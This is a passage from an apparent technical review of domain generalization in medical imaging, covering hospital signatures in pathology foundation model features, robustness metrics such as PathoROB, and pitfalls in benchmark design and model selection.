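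The extra seeds also changed how ordinary training ranked. The team ran 11 other methods, including Mixup and MixStyle, with only three seeds each. With the same three seeds, ordinary training averaged 0.539 across the cohorts, higher than any of the 11. With ten seeds, its average fell to 0.516, below nine of them. The averages for those nine might also have fallen with more seeds, so the study does not establish whether they beat ordinary training.

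In the ten runs, EM₁'s lead over the baseline on AIBL is exactly 0.048 for five seeds in a row, even though both scores vary from seed to seed. Separate training runs would rarely match so closely, which is a good reason for another team to repeat the experiment.

The cohorts also differ in ways that perturbing features cannot correct. People with mild cognitive impairment make up 25% of NACC, 53% of ADNI and 4% of OASIS-3. NACC required a higher dementia-scale score for an Alzheimer's diagnosis than ADNI or AIBL did, so the same person could receive different labels in different cohorts.

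## Pathology foundation models that still encode the hospital

Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on huge collections of tissue images, mostly without labels. Developers often leave the model unchanged, use it to turn each patch of tissue into features, and train only a small classifier on those features. In tests of up to 20 of these models, the features usually revealed which hospital a patch came from. How much this harms a classifier depends largely on whether hospital and diagnosis are correlated in its training data.

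Using a foundation model without altering it changes what a benchmark needs to test. CORAL, DANN and IRM use penalties to shape the feature extractor, φ, while it learns the task. When φ is already trained and stays fixed, these penalties can change little, and the result depends on what the features already contain. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* examines how much of the gap between hospitals a better representation closes by itself, and how much still requires an explicit invariance objective.

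Better representations help, as CLIP's results on Camelyon17-WILDS and the tissue-pretrained network's lead among the 30 algorithms showed. But good features can still encode which hospital an image came from. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that self-supervised training rewards a model for capturing whatever recurs in its images, which includes the effects of a laboratory's stain and scanner as well as the tissue.

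### How well the features predict the hospital

To measure this, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) used slides of five cancer types from five medical centres in the TCGA archive. Twenty of the 25 pairs of centre and cancer type had data. The team chose ten slides for each of these pairs and ten patches from each slide, for a total of 2,000 patches. They then trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on the features of ten foundation models.

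The classifier identified the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. Always guessing the most common answer would score 25% on either task.

The two results are not strictly comparable because every patch shows the stain, but some may not show enough tissue to identify the organ. The paper also does not describe keeping each slide's patches together during cross-validation, so a classifier might do well on both tasks by recognizing the slide.

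The errors are stronger evidence that the centre matters. De Jong's team also used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among the patches with the most similar features. It mistakes a breast patch for colon when colon patches are the most common among these neighbours. Breast and colon slides came from all five centres in equal numbers, so by chance one in five of these misleading neighbours would share the patch's own centre. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it was more than 95% among the closest misleading neighbours.

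### Two versions of the robustness index

The robustness index, which de Jong and colleagues introduced, turns this into a single number. For each patch i, it finds the k patches with the most similar features, where k is 50. If y is the cancer type and c the centre, the index is

R_k = (number of neighbours j with y_j = y_i) / (number of neighbours j with c_j = c_i),

with each count summed over all patches before dividing. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

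Jonah Kömen, Edwin de Jong and colleagues changed the formula for PathoROB, a public benchmark that they released in 2025. The difference is easiest to see with a tumour patch from hospital A and its ten nearest neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 4 | 2 |
| Normal | 3 | 1 |

Six neighbours show tumour and seven come from A, so the original index is 6/7, or 0.86. PathoROB counts only the neighbours that match the patch in exactly one respect. SO is the number with the same class from another hospital, and OS is the number with another class from the same hospital:

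SO / (SO + OS) = 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.40

This version always lies between 0 and 1. It also excludes the four tumour neighbours from A, which distort the original index by counting in both its numerator and its denominator, pulling it towards 1. With 40 more such neighbours, the original index would be 46/47, or 0.98, while PathoROB's would still be 0.40.

A score of 1 on the original index is also less impressive than it seems, because features that carried no information would score about 1 on de Jong's mix of slides. Their neighbours would match by cancer type 21% of the time and by centre equally often.

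### PathoROB: 20 models and 34 medical centres

PathoROB consists of four datasets with about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose members helped build it. The images come from the Camelyon slides, TCGA and a collection of oesophageal tissue. The designers balanced the classes across centres so that the centre alone does not predict the class.

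All 20 models the team tested had robustness deficits. Linear classifiers could identify the medical centre from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, cite robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data.

With only 20 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.87. The correlation also can't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its variety, since larger collections often cover more laboratories. A large training set alone does not make a model robust. On PathoROB's Camelyon data, Grisi's team measured a robustness index of 0.013 for Hibou-L, which was trained on more than a million slides, and 0.662 for CONCH, which was trained on about 21,000. CONCH was trained on captions as well as images, and BIFOLD reports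 that models of this kind were among the most robust.

Kömen's team also tried to correct the models without retraining them. They combined stain normalization with batch correction, which changes the features to reduce differences between centres. These corrections substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

Like CORAL's penalty, batch correction can make a good feature worse when prevalence differs between hospitals. In its simplest form, it subtracts each hospital's average features. Suppose a feature equals 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue. At a hospital where 80% of patches show tumour, the average is 0.8, so the corrected value for tumour is 0.2. At a hospital where 20% of patches show tumour, the corrected value is 0.8. The feature now has different values for tumour at the two hospitals, although it originally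 separated tumour from normal tissue perfectly. PathoROB avoids this problem by using balanced datasets, but data from a hospital's own patients might not be balanced.

### Can a classifier ignore the hospital?

A classifier does not have to use everything in its features. If one direction in the feature space encodes the hospital and another encodes tumour, a linear classifier can give the hospital direction a weight of zero. Galstyan's experiments support this objection, since a frozen network did well at a new hospital even though its features could be used to tell where patches came from.

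De Jong's team doubts that the two kinds of information separate so neatly, because patients also differ between centres. The team found that the patches logistic regression got wrong were more often ones that the nearest-neighbour classifier had confused with patches from the same centre. This suggests that the centre affects linear classifiers too, but both classifiers could misclassify an ambiguous patch for other reasons.

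PathoROB offers a more direct test. Researchers train a linear classifier on a model's frozen features many times, and each time they link centre and class more closely in the training data. They measure the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each centre supplies only one class. The total number of patches from each class and centre stays the same. With 400 patches, two classes and two hospitals, the training sets could look like this:

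| V | Tumour, hospital A | Normal, hospital A | Tumour, hospital B | Normal, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The test data stay balanced, so a classifier that relies on the hospital loses accuracy as V rises. In one of BIFOLD's examples, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

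PathoROB reports the average percentage fall in accuracy from its level at V = 0. Grisi and colleagues argue that this can hide how serious a loss is. In a task with two classes, falling from 60% to 50% and from 95% to 79.2% are both drops of about 17%, but the first reduces accuracy to chance, while the second removes only 35% of the classifier's margin above chance. They therefore divide each loss by the original margin above chance.

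By this measure, models with a higher robustness index lost less. Across three datasets, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.92 when the test patches came from the training centres, and between 0.65 and 0.84 when they came from new ones. The index therefore helps predict which features will mislead a classifier when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in its training data. The objection is more convincing when the training data are balanced, because the hospital is then less useful for predicting the diagnosis.

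*Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* compares ten models on ordinary tasks, using two collections. Performance stayed high across new centres and scanners when the models had to decide whether a whole slide contained tumour, but clearly fell when they had to sort patches into several tissue types. Virchow2 and UNI2-h held up best on the harder task, and Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 lost the most, which broadly fits their robustness scores.

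In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the stain and scanner under controlled conditions in tests on soft tissue tumours. They found the models encouragingly robust, particularly UNI2-h, Virchow and TITAN, and especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This suggests that a classifier can learn to ignore some of the variation if its training data show that the variation does not matter.

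### A margin for every patch

The robustness index can be based on a small part of the data. PathoROB uses the number of neighbours that gives the best classification accuracy, which was 11 for the Camelyon patches in Grisi's study. Most of a patch's 11 nearest neighbours shared both its class and its hospital, so the index ignored them. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of patches had any neighbour that the index included. Two models' scores could therefore be based on different patches.

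Grisi's team proposes a measure called the cross-confounder robustness margin (CRoMa), which gives every patch a score. It searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals, and the five nearest of another class from the same hospital. If d_SO and d_OS are the average distances to these two groups, the margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

When d_SO is 0.2 and d_OS is 0.3, the margin is 0.2, so the patch lies closer to its own kind of tissue. Swapping the distances gives a margin of −0.2, meaning the patch lies closer to a different kind of tissue from its own hospital.

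The team tested 20 models. On Camelyon, 13 of them had a positive median margin, and the medians ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. Although Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of patches with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. Even these two models, the best by median, produced features for some patches that reflected the hospital more than the tissue.

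The margin adds little for ranking models. Its ranking on Camelyon had a correlation of 0.95 with the robustness index's ranking, and it predicted the losses in PathoROB's linked-data test about as well as the index did. A simpler measure, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital, gave almost the same ranking in reverse, with a correlation of −0.94. The margin is more useful for finding the patches at risk. A developer could check, for example, whether they come mainly from one hospital or one kind of tumour, although Grisi's team has not yet shown that this works in practice.

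The rankings were similar on the other two datasets. The main exception was Midnight-12k, which ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on both of the others. It had trained only on TCGA, which supplied one of those datasets, but it also led on the oesophageal data after the team removed the TCGA cases, so overlap with its training data does not fully explain its lead.

### PANDA-PLUS-Bench: nine slides from one hospital

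Features can also identify individual slides from the same hospital. PANDA-PLUS-Bench contains 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at Radboud. The task is to classify patches as benign or as cancer of a particular Gleason pattern, which describes how abnormal the glands look. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can determine whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

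Ebbert and Della Corte trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on the features of seven models. When they trained and tested on different patches from the same slide, accuracy was between 71.5% and 79.6%. When they trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth, it fell to between 47.2% and 59.7%. The features also predicted which slide a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance.

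The slides' different mixes of tissue explain some of the drop. Always guessing the most common class on each slide would average 55.4%, while always guessing pattern 4, the most common class overall, would average 46.4%. A classifier could therefore gain about nine points from knowing a slide's mix, without examining the tissue. The models also transferred poorly to new slides, where the weakest beat the constant guess of pattern 4 by less than a point.

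HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, did best on new slides even though its features were the most accurate for predicting which slide a patch came from. This supports the view that features can encode their source without ruining the classifier. But HistoEncoder received larger patches than the other models, which may have helped it recognize the glands. The ranking is also uncertain because there were only nine slides.

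Slides remained easy to identify after Ebbert and Della Corte converted the patches to greyscale. The signature must therefore include more than colour, perhaps texture or traces of image compression. This would limit what stain normalization can achieve.

### Fine-tuning for robustness

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) retrained ten foundation models to be less sensitive to stains and scanners, instead of correcting their features afterwards. The table shows each model before and after retraining. The patch score comes from linear classifiers on THUNDER, a collection of 16 patch datasets, and the slide score is an average over 63 tasks such as predicting mutations and survival.

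| Model | Robustness index | Patch score | Slide score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 86.3 → 85.5 | 55.6 → 57.3 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 84.4 → 84.6 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 83.7 → 84.0 | 54.4 → 56.8 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 → 0.918 | 85.1 → 85.3 | 54.0 → 55.8 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 84.8 → 85.1 | 55.4 → 56.8 |
| AquaViT | 0.793 → 0.875 | 82.7 → 82.4 | 56.2 → 57.1 |
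| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 → 0.885 | 82.4 → 83.0 | 54.5 → 56.7 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 → 0.868 | 83.5 → 82.4 | 56.7 → 56.9 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 79.3 → 80.7 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 80.2 → 79.8 | 53.3 → 55.0 |

The robustness index and the slide score rose for every model. The patch score fell slightly for four of the ten models, by at most 1.1 points, although the researchers report no trade-off between robustness and performance. Eight models improved in the overall THUNDER ranking, but that ranking also includes resistance to deliberately altered images. Without that part, six models improve, one stays the same and three get worse.

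On the Camelyon patches, the original Phikon-v2 features clustered by medical centre, with no relation to whether a patch showed cancer. After fine-tuning on data from none of the five centres, the clusters largely matched cancer instead. Much of the hospital signature may come from the scanner, because in the original features the three centres that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster, while the other two, each with a different scanner, formed their own.

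Filiot's team suggests that corrections to the finished features, such as CORAL's covariance matching, cannot fully remove this signature. In H-optimus-0, fine-tuning made features from different scanners easier to match about eight layers earlier. This shows that fine-tuning changes more than the last layer, but it doesn't show that a simpler correction would have failed.

Other teams cannot yet repeat the procedure because the preprint does not describe its training data or objective, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out. That paper introduces an open alternative, SPECTRA, which uses 91 versions of the same tissue samples, made with 13 stains and seven scanners. At each training step, it takes patches from the same 900 locations in two versions. For each patch in one version, the model learns to pick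 out the patch from the same location among the 900 in the other. All 900 candidates share a stain and scanner, so recognizing either does not help. Like MBDG, SPECTRA compares images of matching tissue, but its variations come from real laboratories instead of a generative network.

SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven models tested, by between 0.048 for Virchow2 and 0.366 for Phikon-v2. Nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on the same data barely changed. The researchers used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep, so these robustness gains may be slightly too high. On the downstream benchmarks, which they did not use for that choice, the models did better on average at predicting gene activity and classifying slides.

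In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used strong augmentation to train a small add-on to a foundation model and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting features.

Filiot's team acknowledges that a higher robustness index does not directly show that a classifier will work better at a new hospital. In SPECTRA's results, calibration got worse for several models even as their robustness improved. A hospital that acts on a fixed probability threshold could therefore make worse decisions with such a model, even though its features reveal less about where the slide came from.

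## How benchmark design changes the answer

Stain augmentation added 25 points of accuracy on the Camelyon17 slides in one study and less than one point in another. The table compares the main benchmarks on design choices that can cause such differences. Each result is a method's lead over ordinary training (ERM) on a 100-point scale, so an AUROC lead of 0.01 counts as 1 point. A dash marks a comparison the studies did not make. Where the chest X-ray row has two results, the first is for eight labels and the second is for pneumonia.

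| Benchmark | Sites; domain | Size of the shift | ERM recipe | Data for model selection | Invariance | Augmentation | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 5; hospital | at least half of a 23-point drop | DenseNet from scratch, no stain changes | validation hospital | CORAL −10.8, IRM −6.1 | stain jitter +25.3 | Fish +9.0 |
| HistoDomainBed, Camelyon17 task | 5; hospital | no oracle; ERM scores 95.4 | ImageNet ResNet, standard augmentation | training hospitals | CORAL +0.5, IRM −0.7 | stain +0.7 | MLDG −0.5 |
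| Chest X-rays | 4; dataset | ERM 3.2 and 12.3 below the oracle | ImageNet DenseNet, flips, rotations, crops | training hospitals | CORAL −0.7 and +3.8 | – | MLDG −5.9 and −11.8 |
| eICU, original split | 200; region | none | recurrent network, hourly records | training or validation regions | none above ERM | – | MLDG −0.3 |
| Four intensive care databases | over 200; database | up to 21 points | vital signs and laboratory tests | training databases | CORAL −0.8, VREx −3.8 | – | MLDG −1.0 |
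| Prostate MRI | 6; site | about 3 points for one method | segmentation network, strong augmentation | validation sites | – | basic set +3.5 | – |
| M&Ms heart MRI | 6; scanner maker | 1.1 points on Canon, 5.2 on GE | nnU-Net | hidden validation scans | adversarial entries 6th and 10th | top three entries | – |
| PathoROB | 34; medical centre | set by the designers | linear classifier on frozen features | – | batch correction with stain normalization helped | – | – |

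The rows differ in several ways at once, so they cannot show which choice mattered most. Some of the tests also leave little room for improvement. ERM scored 95.4 on HistoDomainBed's Camelyon17 task, so no method could have beaten it by more than 4.6 points, and the original eICU split had no performance drop to correct.

The size of a shift also depends on what the model predicts. *On the limits of cross-domain* (2020), a presentation of Cohen's X-ray study, gives early results for a network trained on NIH images and tested on PadChest. Its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.60 for infiltration and from 0.81 to 0.74 for nodules, but rose from 0.73 to 0.83 for pneumonia. A benchmark would therefore show a large drop between these two hospitals if it used infiltration, but none if it used pneumonia. The higher pneumonia score does not prove that nothing changed, because the PadChest cases may be easier,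 and only an oracle (a model trained on PadChest itself) could settle that.

### Hospitals are the sample

A hospital considering a model wants to know how well the model will work at a hospital where it hasn't been tested. Each test hospital counts as one observation for that question, no matter how many slides it supplies.

Sharshar and colleagues report a separate score for each Camelyon17 hospital. For each one, the table shows the accuracy of DenseNets trained from scratch on the other four hospitals, using either ERM or AdverIN, a rival method that alters image intensity. The last column shows PhaseAT's lead over ERM when both started from ImageNet weights.

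| Held-out hospital | ERM | AdverIN | AdverIN's lead | PhaseAT's lead, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 81.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 84.5 | 88.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 2.1 | −5.7 |
| Average | 77.9 | 80.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 7.4 | 8.1 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

ERM's average has a standard error of 7.4/√5, or 3.3 points. With only five hospitals, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, from roughly 69% to 87%. The range for a single new hospital is wider, from about 55% to 100%. More seeds would barely narrow either range, because ERM's standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.7 points at any hospital. Both ranges also assume the five hospitals are a random sample of those that might use the model, but all five are Dutch.

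Which test hospital is hardest depends on the network. Hospital 2 was the hardest for the DenseNet, at 67.2%, but a ResNet-18 scored 79.0% there and 60.4% at hospital 4. The training hospital also affects accuracy. When Sharshar's team trained ERM on one hospital at a time, accuracy at hospital 4 ranged from 38.3% to 56.5%.

Comparing two methods is easier than predicting the score of one, because some hospitals are harder for both methods, and subtracting the scores hospital by hospital removes that shared difficulty. The five differences vary so little that the interval for AdverIN's 2.7-point lead is ±1.0 points. It would be ±11 points if we ignored which scores came from the same hospital.

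Pairing does not remove the uncertainty that arises when a method's lead changes from hospital to hospital. PhaseAT's lead with a pretrained network is 1.0 ± 5.3 points, and the uncertainty is this large because it gained 6.2 points at one hospital and lost 5.7 at another. If differences always varied this much, a study would need about 140 hospitals to have a good chance of confirming a true lead of one point. ERM's gain from pretraining is much clearer, at 12.8 ± 6.5 points, and appears at all five hospitals.

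Sharshar's team ran paired tests across random seeds instead of hospitals. A significant result therefore means that retraining would probably give the same ranking at these five hospitals, but it does not show that the ranking would hold at a sixth.

The paired intervals above are somewhat too narrow, because leave-one-hospital-out testing reuses data. With five hospitals, any two training sets share three of their four hospitals. If hospital 3's slides happen to make AdverIN work well, they can raise four of the five differences together. When n differences have a correlation of ρ with one another, the usual formula understates the standard error by a factor of

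√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ)].

For five hospitals and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.5, which widens AdverIN's interval from ±1.0 to ±1.5. Its lead would hold even at a correlation of 0.5, where the factor is 2.4. A single round of leave-one-hospital-out testing cannot show the true correlation, so a lead that only just passes the ordinary test is doubtful.

Winning at all five hospitals is also weaker evidence that a method is better than it looks. If two methods were equally good and chance decided the winner at each hospital, one of them would win all five 1 time in 16.

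### Which hospitals should select the model

Studies disagree about whether to choose settings using data from the training hospitals or from a separate validation hospital. Using the validation hospital raised ERM's accuracy by 4.5 points on Camelyon17 but lowered most scores on the chest X-rays. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) compared the two approaches on Camelyon17 and on wildlife photographs and found that neither was consistently better. The methods' relative performance was similar under both.

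A simple model explains how these results can all be right. A developer trains k candidates and keeps the one with the best selection score. If selection scores and test scores follow a joint bell curve, the chosen model will beat the average candidate at the test hospital by about

ρ · σ · m_k,

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores across candidates, σ is the standard deviation of the test scores, and m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. For ten candidates, m_k is 1.54. If σ is 5 points and ρ is 0.5, selection gains 3.8 points. If ρ is −0.2, it loses 1.5.

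The better rule is therefore the one whose scores correlate more strongly with the test scores, and which one that is depends on the hospitals. Scores from the validation region predicted test scores well in the artificial eICU test because the false clue also failed in that region, while ChestX-ray8 scores probably predicted PadChest scores poorly. On Camelyon17, nearly all candidates score well at the training hospitals, so small differences between those scores are weak evidence of which candidate will do better at a new hospital.

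Higher scores at the training hospitals can even accompany lower scores at the test hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, using ten Camelyon17 networks from Koh's team that differed only in their seed. They froze each network's features and retrained its last layer for one to ten passes through the data, with ten new seeds each time, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, accuracy at the test hospital tended to fall as in-distribution accuracy rose.

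The in-distribution scores covered a narrow range, so the team widened it by also training classifiers with a penalty that made them rely on different features from one another. Accuracy at the test hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell, so picking the highest in-distribution score would have missed the models that did best at that hospital. The team argues that earlier studies overlooked such patterns because of how they sampled models. When it kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trend disappeared.

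Camelyon17's training and in-distribution slides overlap, which rewards memorization and may explain part of this trend. But Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, so the overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

The comparisons by Koh's and Zhang's teams don't account for the training data lost by reserving a hospital for validation. Neither team trained on that hospital under either selection rule, but a developer who selects on training-hospital data can add the validation hospital to the training set. A fair test would compare three training hospitals plus one for validation with four training hospitals.

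Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a selection rule. The artificial eICU results support them, since the selection rule affected those results more than the method did. A paper that reports a penalty's best result without a usable way to choose the penalty's strength has therefore described an incomplete method.

### Unequal recipes

Papers that propose a method tend to report larger leads over ERM than neutral comparisons, which are written by researchers with no method of their own to promote. The table shows how far the best special training method led ERM in each paper.

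| Data | Paper proposing a method | Neutral comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, official test hospital | MBDG +21.5 | GroupDRO −1.9 |
| Camelyon17, each hospital in turn | PhaseAT +7.8 | CORAL +0.5 |
| Chest X-rays | CIV-DG, about +4 | IRM −0.5 on eight labels, CORAL +3.8 on pneumonia |
| eICU | UdonCare +10.8 | MLDG −0.3 |

The newer methods may really be better, since none of these neutral comparisons included them. The tasks also differ within some rows, especially for eICU, where one study predicted readmission and the other death. But MorphGen's and CIV-DG's leads over the baseline both fell by more than half when the baseline shared more of the new method's setup.

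Tuning can create a lead in the same way. If a useless method has 15 settings with the same true accuracy, and chance moves each measured score by about 2 points, the best of the 15 will score about 3.5 points above the true accuracy on the data used to choose it. This gain disappears on fresh data, but the developer will report it if they chose the setting on the test hospital's data. Real settings also differ in quality, so a long search produces a better model, and a fair comparison gives ERM the same search.

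Neutral comparisons often have the opposite weakness of trying too few settings. HistoDomainBed tried three random settings, Zhang's team tried ten, and DomainBed tried twenty. If a penalty works only in a tenth of its range, these searches will miss that part 73%, 35% and 12% of the time, respectively. ERM has no penalty to tune, so a short search hurts it less. If an invariance method scores slightly below ERM in HistoDomainBed, that is therefore weak evidence against the method.

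The cleanest design is to train both ERM and the new method with and without the strong recipe. If the new method outperforms ERM only without the recipe, the method and the recipe fix the same problem, and augmentation is usually the simpler fix.

### When pretraining has already covered the test

Pretraining raised the score of empirical risk minimization (ERM) more than most specialized methods did. But it can also make the test a less reliable measure of generalization, because the network may already have learned from images similar to the test images.

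In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for such leaks in collections of everyday images. They compared two ways of training a network from ImageNet weights. One updated only the last layer, so the result depended mostly on the pretrained features. The other updated the whole network, which let it learn more from the training domains.

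On photographs and drawings of household and office objects, training only the last layer scored 67.9% on unseen domains and training all layers scored 65.5%. Learning more from the training domains did not help, which suggests that the score came mainly from ImageNet pretraining. On sketches, which look little like ImageNet's photographs, training only the last layer scored 45.9% and training all layers scored 77.1%. In most cases, the advantage of training only the last layer was larger on test domains with a closer measured resemblance to ImageNet.

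Another possible reason, besides a leak, is that training the whole network can damage good general features. That damage would show up most where the features already suited the test. Either way, a method could rank higher by preserving pretrained features better, without learning anything from the differences between domains. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) raise the same doubt about recent progress, since stronger pretrained networks arrived along with the new methods.

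Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or starting from weights learned without labels. With one set of weights learned without labels, training only the last layer scored 43.4% on the household and office objects, while training the whole network scored 57.3%, so the warning sign disappeared.

This advice needs changing for pathology. For medical benchmarks, the source of the pretraining images matters more than whether they had labels. ImageNet's photographs are unlikely to reveal much about a particular hospital's slides. The greater risk comes from networks pretrained on tissue images. Most of these networks learned without labels, but if their training images include slides from the test hospital, they have already seen the stain and scanner that the test is supposed to keep new. HistoDomainBed's best entry on the HISTOPANTUM task had a similar advantage.

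Yu's team also studied how information about the test data leaks through model selection. Even a researcher who follows the rules can use earlier results on the same test data to narrow the range of settings in advance. The team proposes testing each trained model on several unseen domains, because settings that suit one domain by luck rarely suit three. On one group of domains from a collection of photographs and drawings, choosing settings on the test data raised the average score by 0.82 points with one test domain per model and by 0.53 with three. On one group from another collection, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10.

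Leave-one-hospital-out testing does not provide this protection if researchers choose new settings for each test hospital. The M&Ms and FeTS competitions came closer to providing it because they tested each submitted model on data from several hospitals.

### Accuracy on the line

In many benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and plotted each one's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data. On several datasets, the points fell almost on a straight line. For satellite photographs from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation among 162 models. Changing the settings, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

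The lines are straight only after a probit transform, which converts each accuracy to the matching point on a standard bell curve. Accuracies of 84% and 97.7% become about 1 and 2. On a line through zero with a slope of 0.7, models with those accuracies would score about 76% and 92% on the shifted data, so both would lose accuracy but keep their ranking.

Miller's team shows how such a line can arise in a simple setting with two classes and d features. The shift weakens the useful signal, changes the amount of noise, and moves the class averages in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one a linear classifier uses, so the move hardly affects the classifier. The deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The result fails if the shift lies along the direction the classifier relies on, as it does when a spurious correlation reverses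 at the new hospital.

Camelyon17 was one of the exceptions. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the test hospital. The spread remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten runs. ImageNet pretraining did not tighten the relationship between in-distribution and test-hospital accuracy, and strong augmentation reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

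The team suspects that similar images are part of the cause. When it built test sets of ordinary photographs from a few originals and many altered copies, scores on the shifted data became much more variable. Reducing the variety of the training set had a smaller effect. This explanation fits Camelyon17, whose test patches come from only nine patients.

### Shortcuts that still work at the test hospital

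In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark is flawed if test accuracy rises in a straight line with in-distribution accuracy. If models relied on spurious correlations that failed in the test, higher in-distribution accuracy should often go with lower test accuracy. Where both rise together, they argue, the test does not contain the harmful shifts that domain generalization methods are meant to handle. The straight line can still look encouraging, because it suggests that a developer can improve a model for new hospitals by improving it on familiar data.

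Whether a shortcut does harm depends on how accurate it is at the new hospital. Suppose that in a balanced set of chest X-rays, the edge of the lung correctly indicates whether the lung has collapsed for 75% of patients. The presence or absence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition, is a correct indicator for 90% of patients at the training hospitals. A model trained with ERM relies on the tube and scores 90% there, while a model that ignores the tube scores 75%. If the tube is a correct indicator for 80% of patients at the new hospital, the ERM model is still more accurate, by 80% to 75%. If the tube is correct for only 60%, the ERM model is less accurate.

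The first of these test hospitals would produce accuracy on the line, and an invariance method that correctly dropped the tube would look worse than ERM. The second would reveal ERM's reliance on the tube. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper by members of the same team, states more generally that a test can reveal such reliance only if the non-causal correlation reverses or becomes weak enough in the test data.

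Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which a model learned to recognize the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapsed lung itself. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They recommend building tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where the test contains new kinds of images, from correlation shift, where a feature's link to the label changes. The usual collections of photographs and drawings contain mostly diversity shift.

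The eICU experiments support the critique because special methods clearly beat ERM only after Zhang's team added misleading clues. A finding that "nothing beats ERM" therefore depends partly on which shifts the designers included. Even with the added clues, the special methods failed when the reversal was most extreme.

One argument is that a benchmark should contain the shifts that hospitals encounter in practice. If most shortcuts still work at most hospitals, empirical risk minimization (ERM) is a sensible choice for average accuracy, and a test full of reversed correlations would favour methods that give up accuracy to prevent a rare failure. The appropriate test depends on whether the developer cares more about performance at the typical hospital or at the one where the model does worst.

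A benchmark isn't necessarily a good test of shortcuts just because models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies don't fall on a line. Camelyon17's scores could be scattered because models rely on stain to different degrees. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) treats artifacts of staining and sample collection as possible spurious features in that dataset, and the large gain from stain jitter supports that view. But a test set of nine patients would produce some scatter even without any shortcut.

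### Failures inside a good average

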